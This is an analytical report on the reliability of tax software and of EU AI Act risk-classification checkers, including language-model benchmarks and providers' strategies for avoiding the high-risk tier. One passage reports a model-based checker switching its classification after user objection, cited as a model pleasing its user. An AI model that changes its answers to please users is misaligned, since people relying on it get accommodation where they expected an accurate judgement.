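TIGTA recommended that the IRS test tax software on common scenarios before each filing season. The IRS refused, calling a check of commercial software's legal accuracy a "monumental challenge". TIGTA replied that its auditors had done this for several common situations, using simple scenarios and limited staff. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, also called on the IRS to assess the risks of relying on tax software. *The Social Science of Tax Preparation Software* (Brink, 2016) says that the IRS later adopted most of GAO's recommendations.

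In 2024 the IRS began offering its own program, Direct File. Accounting Today's *IRS underreported costs of Direct File*, summarising an audit of the pilot, says error rates were close to or lower than those of other providers. TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026) found that the IRS rejected 12 percent of submissions in the second season, down from 27 percent in the pilot. The IRS rejects a return when it breaks one of the filing system's automatic rules, so the rejection rate does not measure how often the program misapplied the law. Direct File could have warned users about 41 of these rules before they submitted. Because it did not, 2,037 taxpayers filed 3,144 returns that the IRS rejected. The programmers had fixed seven of the 41 by April 2025, and in October the Treasury announced that the IRS would suspend the program.

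Zucker and Given, who want Direct File back, argue that it could have supplied the missing reference answers for checking commercial tax software. The IRS could enter the same facts into Direct File and a commercial program and investigate any difference. Building Direct File had already required IRS lawyers to issue opinions on several questions of interpretation that the agency had never settled. Even if Direct File misread the law, companies would know which reading the IRS had adopted.

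### AI systems that compute tax

Language models can be used to prepare a tax return without a fixed set of programmed rules. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave the leading models of mid-2025 all the information needed to complete 51 fairly simple US federal returns. The models completed less than a third correctly. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility. *TaxPraBen* (2026) tested 19 general-purpose models on Chinese tax practice and found that all of them struggled with numerical and tax reasoning. Both sets of results mostly reflect the weaknesses of older models and are a poor guide to what the systems of late 2026 can do.

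Other researchers have models write or repair a tax program, which people can then inspect and test. Bae describes two such projects from 2026. Law&Order repairs programs by comparing their results with OpenTaxSolver's, then evaluates them on the *TaxCalcBench* returns, which other people prepared. Synedrion has a model propose metamorphic relations and uses them to correct the software. Bae objects that the project does not check whether a proposed relation reflects only one reading of the law.

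### Who answers for an error

The taxpayer owes the missing tax whatever caused the mistake. Courts have had to decide whether the taxpayer must also pay a penalty, usually 20 percent of the underpayment. In *Langley v. Commissioner* (2013), the US Tax Court held that misusing tax software, even accidentally, is no defence. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues cite the case as showing that users are accountable for bugs, but the line they quote concerns misuse by the taxpayer, not a fault in the program.

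The same court excused a software user in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), accepting that his mistake in entering figures from a tax form was an isolated one made in good faith. The decision came under a procedure for small cases, so it does not bind later courts. Since both taxpayers had made the mistake themselves, neither case settles what happens to someone who enters everything correctly into a faulty program.

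Software companies face less pressure from the authorities. The agreement covering the free programs required companies to guarantee their calculations, but Zucker and Given know of no case in which the IRS penalised a company for inaccurate software. Open-source programs usually come "as is". An AI provider that relied on someone else's classification program would be in the taxpayer's position.

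### One fault on thousands of returns

A faulty tax program repeats its mistake for everyone whose circumstances trigger it. The State of Oregon's *Taxpayers affected by TurboTax error can file amended state return* reports that one error in TurboTax, a leading commercial program, may have led about 12,000 people to overpay their 2023 state tax because the program did not always choose the better of two deductions.

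The Bend Bulletin's *TurboTax error shrinks refunds for some Oregon income tax filers* describes a retiree who noticed that his deductions had fallen since the previous year. He checked the return and found a ticked box that he had not ticked. Leaving it would have cost him $700. According to *Wyden Demands Intuit Help Oregonians Whose Use of TurboTax Misled Them* (2024), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the state's revenue department alerted Intuit, which makes TurboTax, in early April 2024. Intuit later contacted the affected customers and offered them free amendments. When many returns share a software error, the company can trace everyone affected once somebody finds it.

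Software from different suppliers can still share a fault. In 2006, the free programs had to put a marker on returns filed without charge so that the IRS could count them. Eleven of the 20 companies programmed the marker wrongly, and almost 35,000 returns carried it even though the taxpayers had paid. The IRS had relied on the companies to apply the marker and had no process for checking it.

### Questions the program never asks

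In the 2006 tests, 45 percent of the companies' programs did not ask enough questions to establish whether a taxpayer could claim an exemption for a dependant. They calculated the tax correctly if the taxpayer already knew whether they could claim it.

Olson's attorneys entered a self-employed dressmaker's details into tax programs that did not support business income. Four programs displayed a warning that the return showed no income, but gave no other sign of the problem. If she had also earned some bank interest, the warning would not have appeared, and she could have filed a return that omitted all her business income.

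Zucker and Given distinguish "hard accuracy", whether a program gives the right result for the facts entered, from "soft accuracy", whether it leads people to enter the facts that matter. A classification program could apply Article 6(3) perfectly and still lack soft accuracy. If it had no question about whether the CV firm's tool estimates relevant experience, the firm might not realise that this could change the tier.

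### Entries the program accepts

OpenTaxSolver let Ana claim her credit because it accepted line 27 without checking it. The IRS has a second source for many other entries, because employers report wages and banks report interest. Brink cites figures for 2006 that put misreporting at 1 percent for items with substantial reporting of this kind and tax withholding, and at 56 percent for items with little or none, such as business income. The description of an AI system's purpose is closer to business income, because the authority receives no separate report of it from a third party such as a bank or employer.

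People may also adjust an uncertain entry in their favor when they can see its effect. Most tax programs display a running total of the refund or tax due. Brink and Lorraine Lee randomly assigned people to complete a hypothetical return that showed either a refund or tax due. When the amount of cash income was uncertain, those who owed tax reported over 25 percent less of it than those expecting a refund. The gap was much smaller when the researchers removed the display.

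There is little direct evidence that users change earlier answers after seeing the result. The experiment compared what different people reported on an invented return and did not follow anyone revising a real one. Software can also make people more cautious. Brink describes research in which warnings about a possible audit led taxpayers, especially inexperienced ones, to report much more conservatively.

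## Tools that assign an AI system to a risk tier

Some websites and chatbots help providers classify their products under the EU AI Act. A provider describes its product and receives a tier and a list of duties, often free of charge. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) identified 45 such tools and examined 12 in detail. One of the 12, run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The tools are intended mostly for firms and developers with little legal training, who are the least likely to notice a wrong answer.

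### How a decision tree reaches a tier

Six of the 12 checkers are decision trees, in which each answer determines the next question. (Canada's questionnaire for federal departments adds up points instead.) The Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* sets out its tree as a flowchart. If the CV firm from the earlier sections ran its table tool through the July 2025 version, the main steps would be these:

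1. The firm states that it is a provider.
2. It confirms that the tool is not part of a regulated product such as a lift, a car or a medical device.
3. It selects "employment" from the eight areas in Annex III.
4. It answers yes or no to whether the system poses a significant risk of harm to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. "Yes" makes the tool high-risk. "No" leads to a notice about registering the tool and documenting the assessment.
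5. It answers further questions about its location, general-purpose models, banned practices and transparency.

The firm's tier depends almost entirely on step 4. According to a hint below the question, users should answer "no" if the system meets any one of the exemption filter's four conditions. The designers have adopted the reading in which one condition is enough, and a user cannot tell from the tool that another reading exists. The profiling rule comes at the end of the same hint, so a firm that stops reading once it finds a condition that fits its product will click "no" without considering profiling. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) describes a similar tool that makes profiling a separate yes-or-no question, which is safer.

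Anyone with the flowchart can trace how a set of answers leads to a tier, but a checker built on a language model follows no fixed route. The user describes the product in ordinary language, and the model picks out the relevant facts and applies the law to them. This suits unusual products, and the user can ask what the term "preparatory" means. But the result can depend on the wording of the description, earlier messages in the conversation and which model the checker runs on. It also depends on the user mentioning the relevant facts, which the checker may not ask for.

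One of the two conversational checkers that Tao and colleagues examined follows a largely fixed script, so a chat interface doesn't always mean that a model is doing the reasoning.

### Twelve checkers compared

Besides the two conversational checkers, the 12 included two technical tools that analyse documentation or a model's test results, and eight questionnaires, made up of the six decision trees and two with the same questions for every user. The researchers wrote six test cases, including a CV-screening tool, a customer-service chatbot and a spam filter, and ran each through all eight questionnaires to produce 48 reports. They did not establish a definitive legal answer for every output, so the study gives no accuracy rate and is more useful as a catalogue of faults.

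None of the 12 checkers visibly tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before returning a result. One questionnaire classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user ticked "real-time biometric identification", although the ban covers only certain law enforcement uses in public places. The maker of a lawful private system could continue only by falsely ticking "none of the practices mentioned". Users who have to give a false answer to get a sensible result may do so again.

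Only three of the 12 covered the duty to register in the EU database. A provider that claims the exemption filter must register, so a firm that followed another checker's advice could miss one of its few remaining duties. The reports were also vague. On average, 65 percent of their sentences contained a hedging word or phrase, and the researchers say readers often couldn't tell whether the uncertainty came from a missing fact or from the law itself.

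The model-based checker, a customised version of ChatGPT, gave two different tiers for one scenario using the same prompt. It wrongly returned "prohibited" with GPT-4o as the underlying model and correctly returned "high-risk" with GPT-5. In another conversation, the checker first returned "prohibited", then changed its answer to "high-risk" after the user objected.

In this second case, the user was right, and the objection led the checker to correct a mistake. Tao and colleagues present the case as an example of a model pleasing its user, but one conversation can't show whether the checker would also have changed its answer for a user who was wrong.

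In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested the effect of objections more systematically. They put 110 questions about the AI Act to eight assistants, five of them built for regulatory work. In the harder version of the test, the assistant answered at the end of a long conversation, received a message suggesting that its answer was wrong, and then gave a second answer, which was the only one scored. The share of questions answered fully correctly fell from 89 to 86 percent and from 90 to 87 percent for the two best systems. It rose from 71 to 77 percent for the weakest of the three general-purpose systems, apparently because the objection prompted it to correct poor first answers.

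Current assistants therefore seem fairly stable when a user merely expresses doubt. But the message in the test was the same every time and did not argue for any particular answer. A provider that wants a lower tier would argue for one, probably with plausible reasons.

The assistants most often failed questions about the exemption filter. One question was whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. Assistants tended to answer "not necessarily", but the marking scheme required a clear "no", so 45 of 48 judgements were fails. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference. "Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, because a system that profiles people is high-risk even if it only structures information. A checker's error rate on this part of the Act therefore depends on an answer key that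 is open to dispute.

### Comparing nine models' encodings

Without an answer key, encodings can still be compared with each other. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models each encode ten provisions of EU law, including the AI Act's list of banned practices. Each encoding is a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. They then searched for cases where two encodings of the same provision give different answers.

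They explain the method with an invented rule. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis (b) and no ground for deletion applies. The rule lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired (p) and that the person has requested erasure (e), but it does not say whether one ground is enough. One encoding assumes that it is, and the other requires both:

**A: b and not (p or e)**

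**B: b and not (p and e)**

A language model first matches the parts of the two trees that express the same concept. The comparison then goes only as deep as both trees do. If B divides the erasure request into the channels people can use to make it and A does not, the request counts as a single yes-or-no input.

A solver, a program that finds inputs satisfying a logical formula, then looks for a case in which A and B differ. Suppose it finds a case where a hospital has a legal basis for its records, the retention period has expired, and the patient has not asked for erasure. Under A the hospital must delete the records, and under B it may keep them. The solver removes any fact that isn't needed to force the disagreement, excludes all cases with the remaining facts, and searches again. Here it finds one more pattern, in which the patient has asked for erasure but the retention period has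 not expired, and then no disagreements remain. A language model turns selected patterns into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

The two readings of the exemption filter show what this could do for classification. Let L mean that the system has a listed use, P that it profiles people, C that it meets at least one of the four conditions, and S that it poses a significant risk:

**Reading 1, one condition is enough: high-risk if L and (P or not C)**

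**Reading 2, the provider must also rule out significant risk: high-risk if L and (P or not C or S)**

They differ only when L, C and S are true and P is false. That is the CV converter from the section on encoding, which performs a narrow task but loses the second page of some applications. A solver would find it even if nobody had thought of such a product. (Vernie and Grabmair did not test the filter itself.)

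The study produced 90 encodings and 360 pairs, of which 304 had enough in common for a useful comparison. About half of those pairs disagreed on at least one case. The number of distinct disagreement patterns reached 58,283 for one pair, and it was almost unrelated to how much of the two trees matched. A reviewer who sees that two encodings look alike therefore learns little about whether they give the same answers.

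### An even split over race and the police

The most striking disagreement concerns biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups using data about their bodies. The AI Act bans systems that do this to infer race, political opinions and certain other characteristics. The same provision exempts labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement".

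In the test scenario, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from the geometry of their faces. Nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired data. The encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 classify the system as prohibited, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 do not. The ninth model's encoding had no matching branch, so it belongs to neither group.

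The encodings differ because of the word "or". Four treat law enforcement as a sufficient exception, while the other four also require lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause, and Vernie and Grabmair take no side. A company that asked only one model would get a definite answer and wouldn't learn that half of the encodings follow the other interpretation.

Disagreement between encodings can also come from an ordinary mistake. In a consumer-law scenario, Kimi K2.5's encoding differed from two others because it treated a rule about the burden of proof as an additional requirement. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the encodings share. The models saw only the text of each provision, without the guidelines and related articles that a lawyer would consult, so some of the disagreements might disappear with better instructions.

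### How people do

Schnitzer and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested their decision tree on 78 employees of a large industrial company. In the first phase, researchers watched 11 people classify AI systems from their own work, such as software that looks for fights in live video from trains. In the second, 67 people used the tool on their own while it logged their clicks.

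Twenty-one of those 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question on the product route, which asks whether EU product law requires a third-party assessment. Answering it can require knowing the scope and procedures of some 20 separate laws. In the first phase, people also struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act defines differently from the EU's machinery law. Several considered how someone might misuse their system when asked about its intended purpose, which sometimes led them to misclassify it.

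The study measured difficulty and confidence more than accuracy. It does not report what share of classifications were correct, and a person who misreads a question without noticing will not report difficulty with it. In the first phase, half of those who gave feedback felt confident using the tool without help. In the second, users rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, yet only six of the 67 clicked on the contact details. Users consulted definitions and worked examples most often. The Commission's draft guidelines contain such examples, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) calls them the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to apply the rules.

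*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment at Delft University of Technology that measured classification accuracy. Sixteen people who work on AI classified four systems after reading the relevant articles of the draft law and four more with a decision tree. Half the systems were obvious cases mentioned in the draft, and the rest were cases that other researchers had described as difficult. Only the obvious cases had an agreed answer.

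| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, obvious cases | 65.6% (21 of 32) | 71.9% (23 of 32) |
| Agreement, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement, difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

On the agreement scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. People gave only two more correct answers with the decision tree than without it, and everyone used the tree second, so practice may explain the difference. On the difficult cases, people agreed with each other less when they used the tree. Its first question was whether the system might significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values, and users who disagreed about that followed different branches.

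Participants made errors in both directions. Nearly half of those who used the tree to classify a system that recognises patients' emotions put it in the limited-risk tier, when the expected answer was high-risk. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify everything as prohibited. The experiment used the 2021 draft of the Act, which had no exemption filter.

### A benchmark with model-written cases

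Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) offer a larger set of test cases in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*. They had a language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to belong to a particular tier. To demonstrate the set, they ran a fairly small model on it that looked up relevant articles of the Act before choosing a tier.

| Intended tier | Descriptions | Share the model found | Share of its labels that were right | F1 score |
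|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 29% | 97% | 0.45 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages before it and reaches 1 when both are perfect. Most of the errors were over-classifications. The model placed about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems in a higher tier. It also put about ten of the 86 high-risk systems in the wrong tier, but the published figures do not show how many of those it called prohibited and how many it placed too low.

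Each description came from a prompt that asked for a system in a particular tier, and the scores measure agreement with that tier. Most cases are therefore likely to be clearer than real products. The answer key also mistakenly defines limited risk partly by Article 10 of the Act, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the set.

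### Systems that specialists could not place

Real products are harder to classify. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI, working from drafts of the Act, tried to classify a first batch of 106 AI systems used in companies (appliedAI Institute, *Risk Classification Database*, 2024). Liebl and Klein (2023), in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, report that 18 percent were high-risk, 42 percent low-risk and 40 percent unclear. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent.

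Some of that uncertainty came from the law, but the appliedAI Institute notes that missing information about some systems also contributed, and that the analysis did not take the exemption filter into account. A provider knows its product better than an outside researcher does but may know the law less well.

The appliedAI Institute's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used legal experts, a language model and manual checks to classify the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German start-ups. It left 69 (11 percent) unclassified and found that a quarter of the rest were high-risk. The share of unclear cases was down from 40 percent in 2023, but the law, the sample and the method had all changed, so the drop does not measure how much clearer the final text is. The high-risk share does not contradict the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent, which covers all AI applications and not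 only the riskiest at each firm.

### How often honest providers get it wrong

None of these studies gives an error rate for real providers under the final law. The nearest figure is from Delft, where people who work on AI got roughly three in ten obvious cases wrong, but it is based on only 64 answers about a superseded draft. A firm that spends weeks on the decision and pays for advice would probably make fewer mistakes. Mistakes are probably more common for products close to a boundary between tiers, where even specialists disagree or give up.

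Even if a tool errs equally often in both directions, the final classifications may skew toward the lower tier, because firms have more reason to recheck an unwelcome "high-risk" result than a "not high-risk" one. Suppose a chatbot has a 10 percent chance of error in either direction. Firms describe their systems honestly and completely, ask again only after a "high-risk" result, and accept the second answer. If errors in the two answers are independent, a truly high-risk system has a 19 percent chance (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) of ending up in the lower tier, while a system that is not high-risk has a 1 percent chance (0.1 × 0.1) of ending up in the higher tier.

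### Rerunning a tool until the tier drops

A provider determined to get the lower tier would keep rerunning the tool until it returned "not high-risk." If errors were independent, with the same 10 percent chance on each attempt, the probability of at least one wrong "not high-risk" in n attempts would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41 percent after five attempts and 65 percent after ten. In practice errors are not independent, since a model that classifies a clear case correctly will usually do so again, but the provider can improve its odds by rewording the description or leaving out an unfavorable fact.

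A decision tree gives the same result whenever it gets the same answers, but users can easily see which answer to change to get a different result. In the Future of Life Institute's version, the CV firm can go back to the question about significant risk and click "no". That one click changes the result from "high-risk" to "not high-risk", and the tool cannot check whether the new answer is correct.

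When tools disagree, a company could also get the result it wants by switching tools, without misdescribing its product. In the biometric case, four of the eight encodings allowed the system. A company that consulted two of the eight at random would have a 79 percent chance of finding at least one that allowed it, and a company that consulted three would have a 93 percent chance.

A provider can rerun a tool until it returns a lower tier, but there is no evidence yet of how many do. Tao and colleagues list this as a threat because the tools permit it, and they did not observe any provider doing it. In the tax experiment in the previous section, people reported less of their uncertain income when the screen showed that they owed money, which suggests that providers would be tempted to rerun the tools.

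A favourable result from a questionnaire checker has no legal force. Six of the eight checkers carry disclaimers, and a market surveillance authority assesses the system itself, regardless of the checker's result. However, a dated report from a well-known checker would help the provider argue that it had acted in good faith. This matters because a fine under Article 80 can depend on whether the provider misclassified its system to circumvent the rules. The argument would be much weaker if the authority could also see nine earlier reports with the opposite result.

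At present, an authority probably could not tell whether a provider had discarded earlier attempts with a checker. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment but does not mention discarded attempts, and seven of the 12 checkers ask for no account or identifying details. Tao and colleagues recommend that checkers let users export the facts they entered, the assumptions, the route to the result and the result. This would be an improvement because an authority could compare the entered facts with the product, but the provider would still choose which run to export. A checker could close that gap for its own runs by recording every run by each firm, but firms would then have a reason to use a different checker.

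An authority can also run the tools itself. It could enter the provider's sales material into several checkers, or change one fact at a time, as in the metamorphic tests of tax software, to see which facts move the product to another tier.

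## Telling honest error from avoidance and evasion

When an authority finds a hiring tool in the wrong tier, it knows that the provider misclassified it but not why. The provider may have misread the law, relied on a favorable reading that it knew might be rejected, or lied. Applicants face the same risk in each case, but the remedy differs because clearer guidance helps a confused provider and does little to stop a dishonest one.

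A provider makes an honest error when it tries to apply the rule and gets it wrong. The CV firm from the earlier sections would make this kind of error if it added the column for "years of relevant experience" and believed that its table tool still only copied details.

Avoidance means structuring or describing a product so that a lower tier lawfully applies, against the purpose of the rule. The firm might drop the score from its scoring tool and give customers a free spreadsheet whose ordinary formulas turn the table into a ranking. If a court accepted that the spreadsheet was not part of the AI system, applicants would face much the same ranking, but the firm would have none of the high-risk duties.

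Evasion means unlawfully claiming the lower tier through false statements or concealment. The firm would be evading the rules if it sold the scoring tool but registered it as software that "extracts data from CVs".

When avoidance succeeds, the system is correctly classified under the rules, so an authority has nothing to correct and only a change in the law can close the gap. A redesign that removes the risk is not avoidance. If the firm stops ranking people altogether, it has done what legislators wanted. Whether a misclassification is error or evasion depends on what the provider knew, and a provider can keep itself ignorant by not asking its engineers questions whose answers could put the system in a higher tier.

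### A taxonomy of "avoision"

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without breaking the law. They searched the AI Act for loopholes, as a security tester searches a computer system for weak points. They included a strategy only if it complied with the letter of the Act, went against its intent, and left the firm better off than ordinary compliance would. They sorted these strategies into three levels.

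A firm at the first level escapes the Act's scope. It might argue that its product is not an "AI system" because a person makes the final decision, or because the AI only prepares data for ordinary rule-based software. It might also run the model outside the EU and have someone there read the output and decide, so that arguably only a human decision reaches the EU. Seed producers took a comparable route when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, using radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover.

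At the second level, the firm uses an exemption. The Act does not apply to AI developed solely for scientific research, so a company could label commercial work as research and use the results in its products later. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the whaling rules. The Act also exempts much open-source AI, but that exemption does not cover high-risk systems such as a scoring tool for recruiters.

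At the third level, the firm accepts that the Act applies and aims for a lighter category. It might present a high-risk system as a general-purpose model, or choose benchmarks that make a powerful model look weaker. It can also try to change its legal role. A provider could describe the intended use so narrowly that any customer who goes beyond it takes over the provider's duties. A customer could adapt a model through prompts instead of retraining it, and argue that this is not a "substantial modification".

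All of these are hypotheses about AI. Yew and colleagues say there was little documentation of such conduct under the Act when they wrote, so they often relied on precedents from other fields. Those precedents show that firms redesign products around legal categories when doing so is profitable, but not how often AI providers will. Courts may also block some of these practices.

### The truck with removable seats

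The precedent for the third level is Chrysler's 2001 PT Cruiser, a small car that legally counted as a light truck. US fuel-economy rules at the time required a manufacturer's cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks 20.7. The federal definition of a light truck covered vehicles whose rear seats came out to leave a flat cargo floor, as the Cruiser's did, though Yew and colleagues attribute its truck status to the distance between its wheels. Because the Cruiser used less fuel than Chrysler's larger trucks, it raised the company's truck average and let Chrysler sell models that used more fuel while still meeting the standard. This was avoidance rather than evasion because Chrysler hid nothing.

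Yew and colleagues add that the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the seats to avoid a tax on trucks. This detail appears to come from the case of another vehicle, the Ford Transit Connect. Ford shipped these vans to the United States with rear seats, paid the 2.5 percent duty on passenger vehicles instead of the 25 percent duty on cargo vans, and removed the seats after the vans cleared customs. The trade court found this lawful in 2017, but an appeals court disagreed in 2019. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims, without a finding of liability.

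Chrysler's customers received the feature that made the car a truck, whereas Ford's cargo van customers never received the rear seats. Similarly, if an AI provider claims a lower tier because its tool does not rank applicants, an authority can check whether that is still true of the version customers use.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that businesses had until 23 July to comment.

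Software vendor Secure Privacy's guide, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, says that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. Uuk's (2026) roundup of recent Commission activity in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, dated 24 November, mentions no final guidelines.

The draft adopts the more lenient of the two readings of the exemption filter discussed earlier. A provider has to meet only one of the four conditions and does not have to show separately that the system poses no significant risk. But the European Commission also wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly, and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the decision, which partly restores the stricter reading. For example, a CV converter that drops the second page of some applications performs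 a narrow task, but an authority could argue that losing a page influences who gets an interview.

The draft also makes the CV firm's column for "relevant experience" harder to defend. Under the draft, labelling data as "useful" or "less useful", or scoring or ranking it, involves a value judgement and so goes beyond a narrow procedural task. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the employment chapter treats analysing and filtering applications as one high-risk continuum when the analysis may restrict access to jobs. But sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, which requires some prediction, assessment or judgement about them.

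### A token human reviewer

Suppose the firm adds a screen to its scoring tool so that a recruiter must click "approve" before the software rejects anyone. The firm then argues that a human makes the decision and the tool only prepares it.

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, and the tool's purpose is still to evaluate applicants. The European Commission concludes that human involvement does not affect whether a system has a listed use. Human involvement can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider cannot leave the high-risk tier simply by requiring a person to take part. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding a reviewer is part of complying with the tier's rules. A tool that produces a specific recommendation about a case is not doing preparatory work. Our firm's tool would be high-risk in any event because it profiles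 applicants.

An authority therefore does not have to prove that the reviewer is a token, which would be difficult. The quality of the review matters mainly for the condition on detecting decision patterns, where the draft requires the review to be "meaningful and comprehensive".

Yew and colleagues consider a bolder version of the argument, in which having a reviewer means the product is not an AI system under the Act, because the software only gives advice. This looks weak, because the Act's definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among their outputs.

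### An education product sold as a general-purpose model

Software that grades students or decides on admissions is high-risk. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are lighter for most of them. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could therefore sell an education product as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools, and reach the same classrooms with fewer requirements.

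In the European Commission's draft, vague descriptions count against the provider. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may be hard to rebut because many providers openly advertise uses in recruitment and public administration.

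The presumption would cover the disguised grading product, but also a general chatbot whose maker never thought about schools. The Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, so a provider could also challenge the presumption by arguing that the Commission is using foreseeability to create an intention the provider never had.

The paragraph also concerns systems, but a company might supply only a model for others to build on. If a school software firm turned that model into a grading tool and sold it under its own name, the firm would be the provider of the high-risk system. Whether the model's supplier had avoided anything would then depend on how much of the grading tool it had already built.

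### One system in several harmless-looking parts

The CV firm could split its scoring tool into three products. One extracts employment histories, another matches job titles to a vacancy, and the third sorts a table by the column the customer selects. The firm could then claim the filter for each product.

Under the draft, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A module then loses any exemption it would have had on its own. The European Commission says it wants to prevent circumvention "by system design", and extends the rule to AI agents that work together. According to Freshfields, the remaining exemption is limited to procedural or preparatory components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

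An add-on could change the tier of a product that the firm classified honestly. A table tool may be exempt when the firm sells it alone, but part of a high-risk system once the firm sells an add-on that ranks the rows. The engineers who wrote the tool may not know that the sales team has launched the add-on.

Splitting a program into modules is ordinary engineering, so the design alone is weak evidence of motive. It would be more suspicious if the firm always sold the three modules together, at one price, with instructions for connecting them. The hardest case is when the modules come from different companies and only the customer combines them. The customer may then become the provider under Article 25, on which the Commission is preparing separate guidelines.

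### Terms of service that forbid what the marketing promotes

A provider's terms might prohibit using its assistant for recruitment while its website features a personnel manager who shortlisted 400 applicants in an afternoon.

Sales material legally counts towards a system's intended purpose. The European Commission says that excluding a use in the terms is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials.

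Authorities can investigate this case from public documents, without access to the software. The contradiction doesn't prove evasion, because lawyers may have written the terms and a marketing agency may have written the website, with nobody comparing them. That explanation stops being credible if the firm leaves the advertisement up after an authority or a customer has pointed out the conflict.

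A careful provider could describe its product narrowly and consistently in all its materials while knowing that most of its customers use it for hiring. The draft does little to address this because it treats the intended use as whatever purpose the provider defines. A system whose defined purpose includes no listed use cannot be high-risk on that route.

### Why intent matters

A provider's intent determines whether it can be fined for the original mistake as well as ordered to correct it. Article 80(7), in the 2024 text reproduced by activeMind.legal, provides for a fine when the authority "establishes" that the provider misclassified the system as not high-risk "in order to circumvent the application of requirements".

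The clause therefore applies only if the classification was wrong and the provider's purpose was circumvention. Avoidance that succeeds in law is outside the clause because the classification was right. If the avoidance fails, it may be covered even if the provider told no lies, because the clause does not mention deception.

Almost every provider that claims the filter wants to avoid the high-risk duties, so wanting the lower tier can't be enough on its own to trigger the clause. The clause makes more sense if it requires the provider to have known, or at least suspected, that its classification was wrong. The wording leaves open whether carelessness counts, as when a firm never reads the profiling rule. Article 99 lists the "intentional or negligent character" of an infringement among the factors that affect a fine, but this factor matters only once a fine is available.

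The written assessment is likely to be important evidence of whether a misclassification was an honest error. The European Commission expects it to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system has a listed use, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile people. A provider that gave real reasons on each point can show that it tried to classify the system correctly. This will be harder for a provider that left out the profiling question.

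A similar problem has existed in US employment law for decades. Companies decide for themselves whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. They must withhold income tax and pay payroll taxes for employees, but generally not for contractors. The tax test depends largely on how much control the company has over the work, which is as open to interpretation as the term "preparatory".

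Section 530 of the Revenue Act of 1978 protects some companies that misclassify employees as contractors. A company owes no federal employment taxes on the workers if it reported their pay as contractors' income, treated no one in a similar position as an employee, and had a "reasonable basis" for its decision. A court ruling, an earlier tax audit that raised no objection, a long-standing industry practice, or professional advice can provide that basis.

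Companies that don't qualify for this protection still pay reduced rates under the tax code, unless they intentionally disregarded the rules. Intent also matters under federal wage law, which normally lets workers claim two years of unpaid wages, but three if the violation was wilful. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that wilful violations include those committed in reckless disregard of the law.

The American tax rule is based mainly on what the company relied on and how consistently it behaved, both of which leave records. Article 80(7) is harder to apply because an authority must establish the provider's purpose. Under a "reasonable basis" test for AI providers, an authority would ask what guidance or advice the firm had when it claimed the filter, and whether it described the tool differently to its customers.

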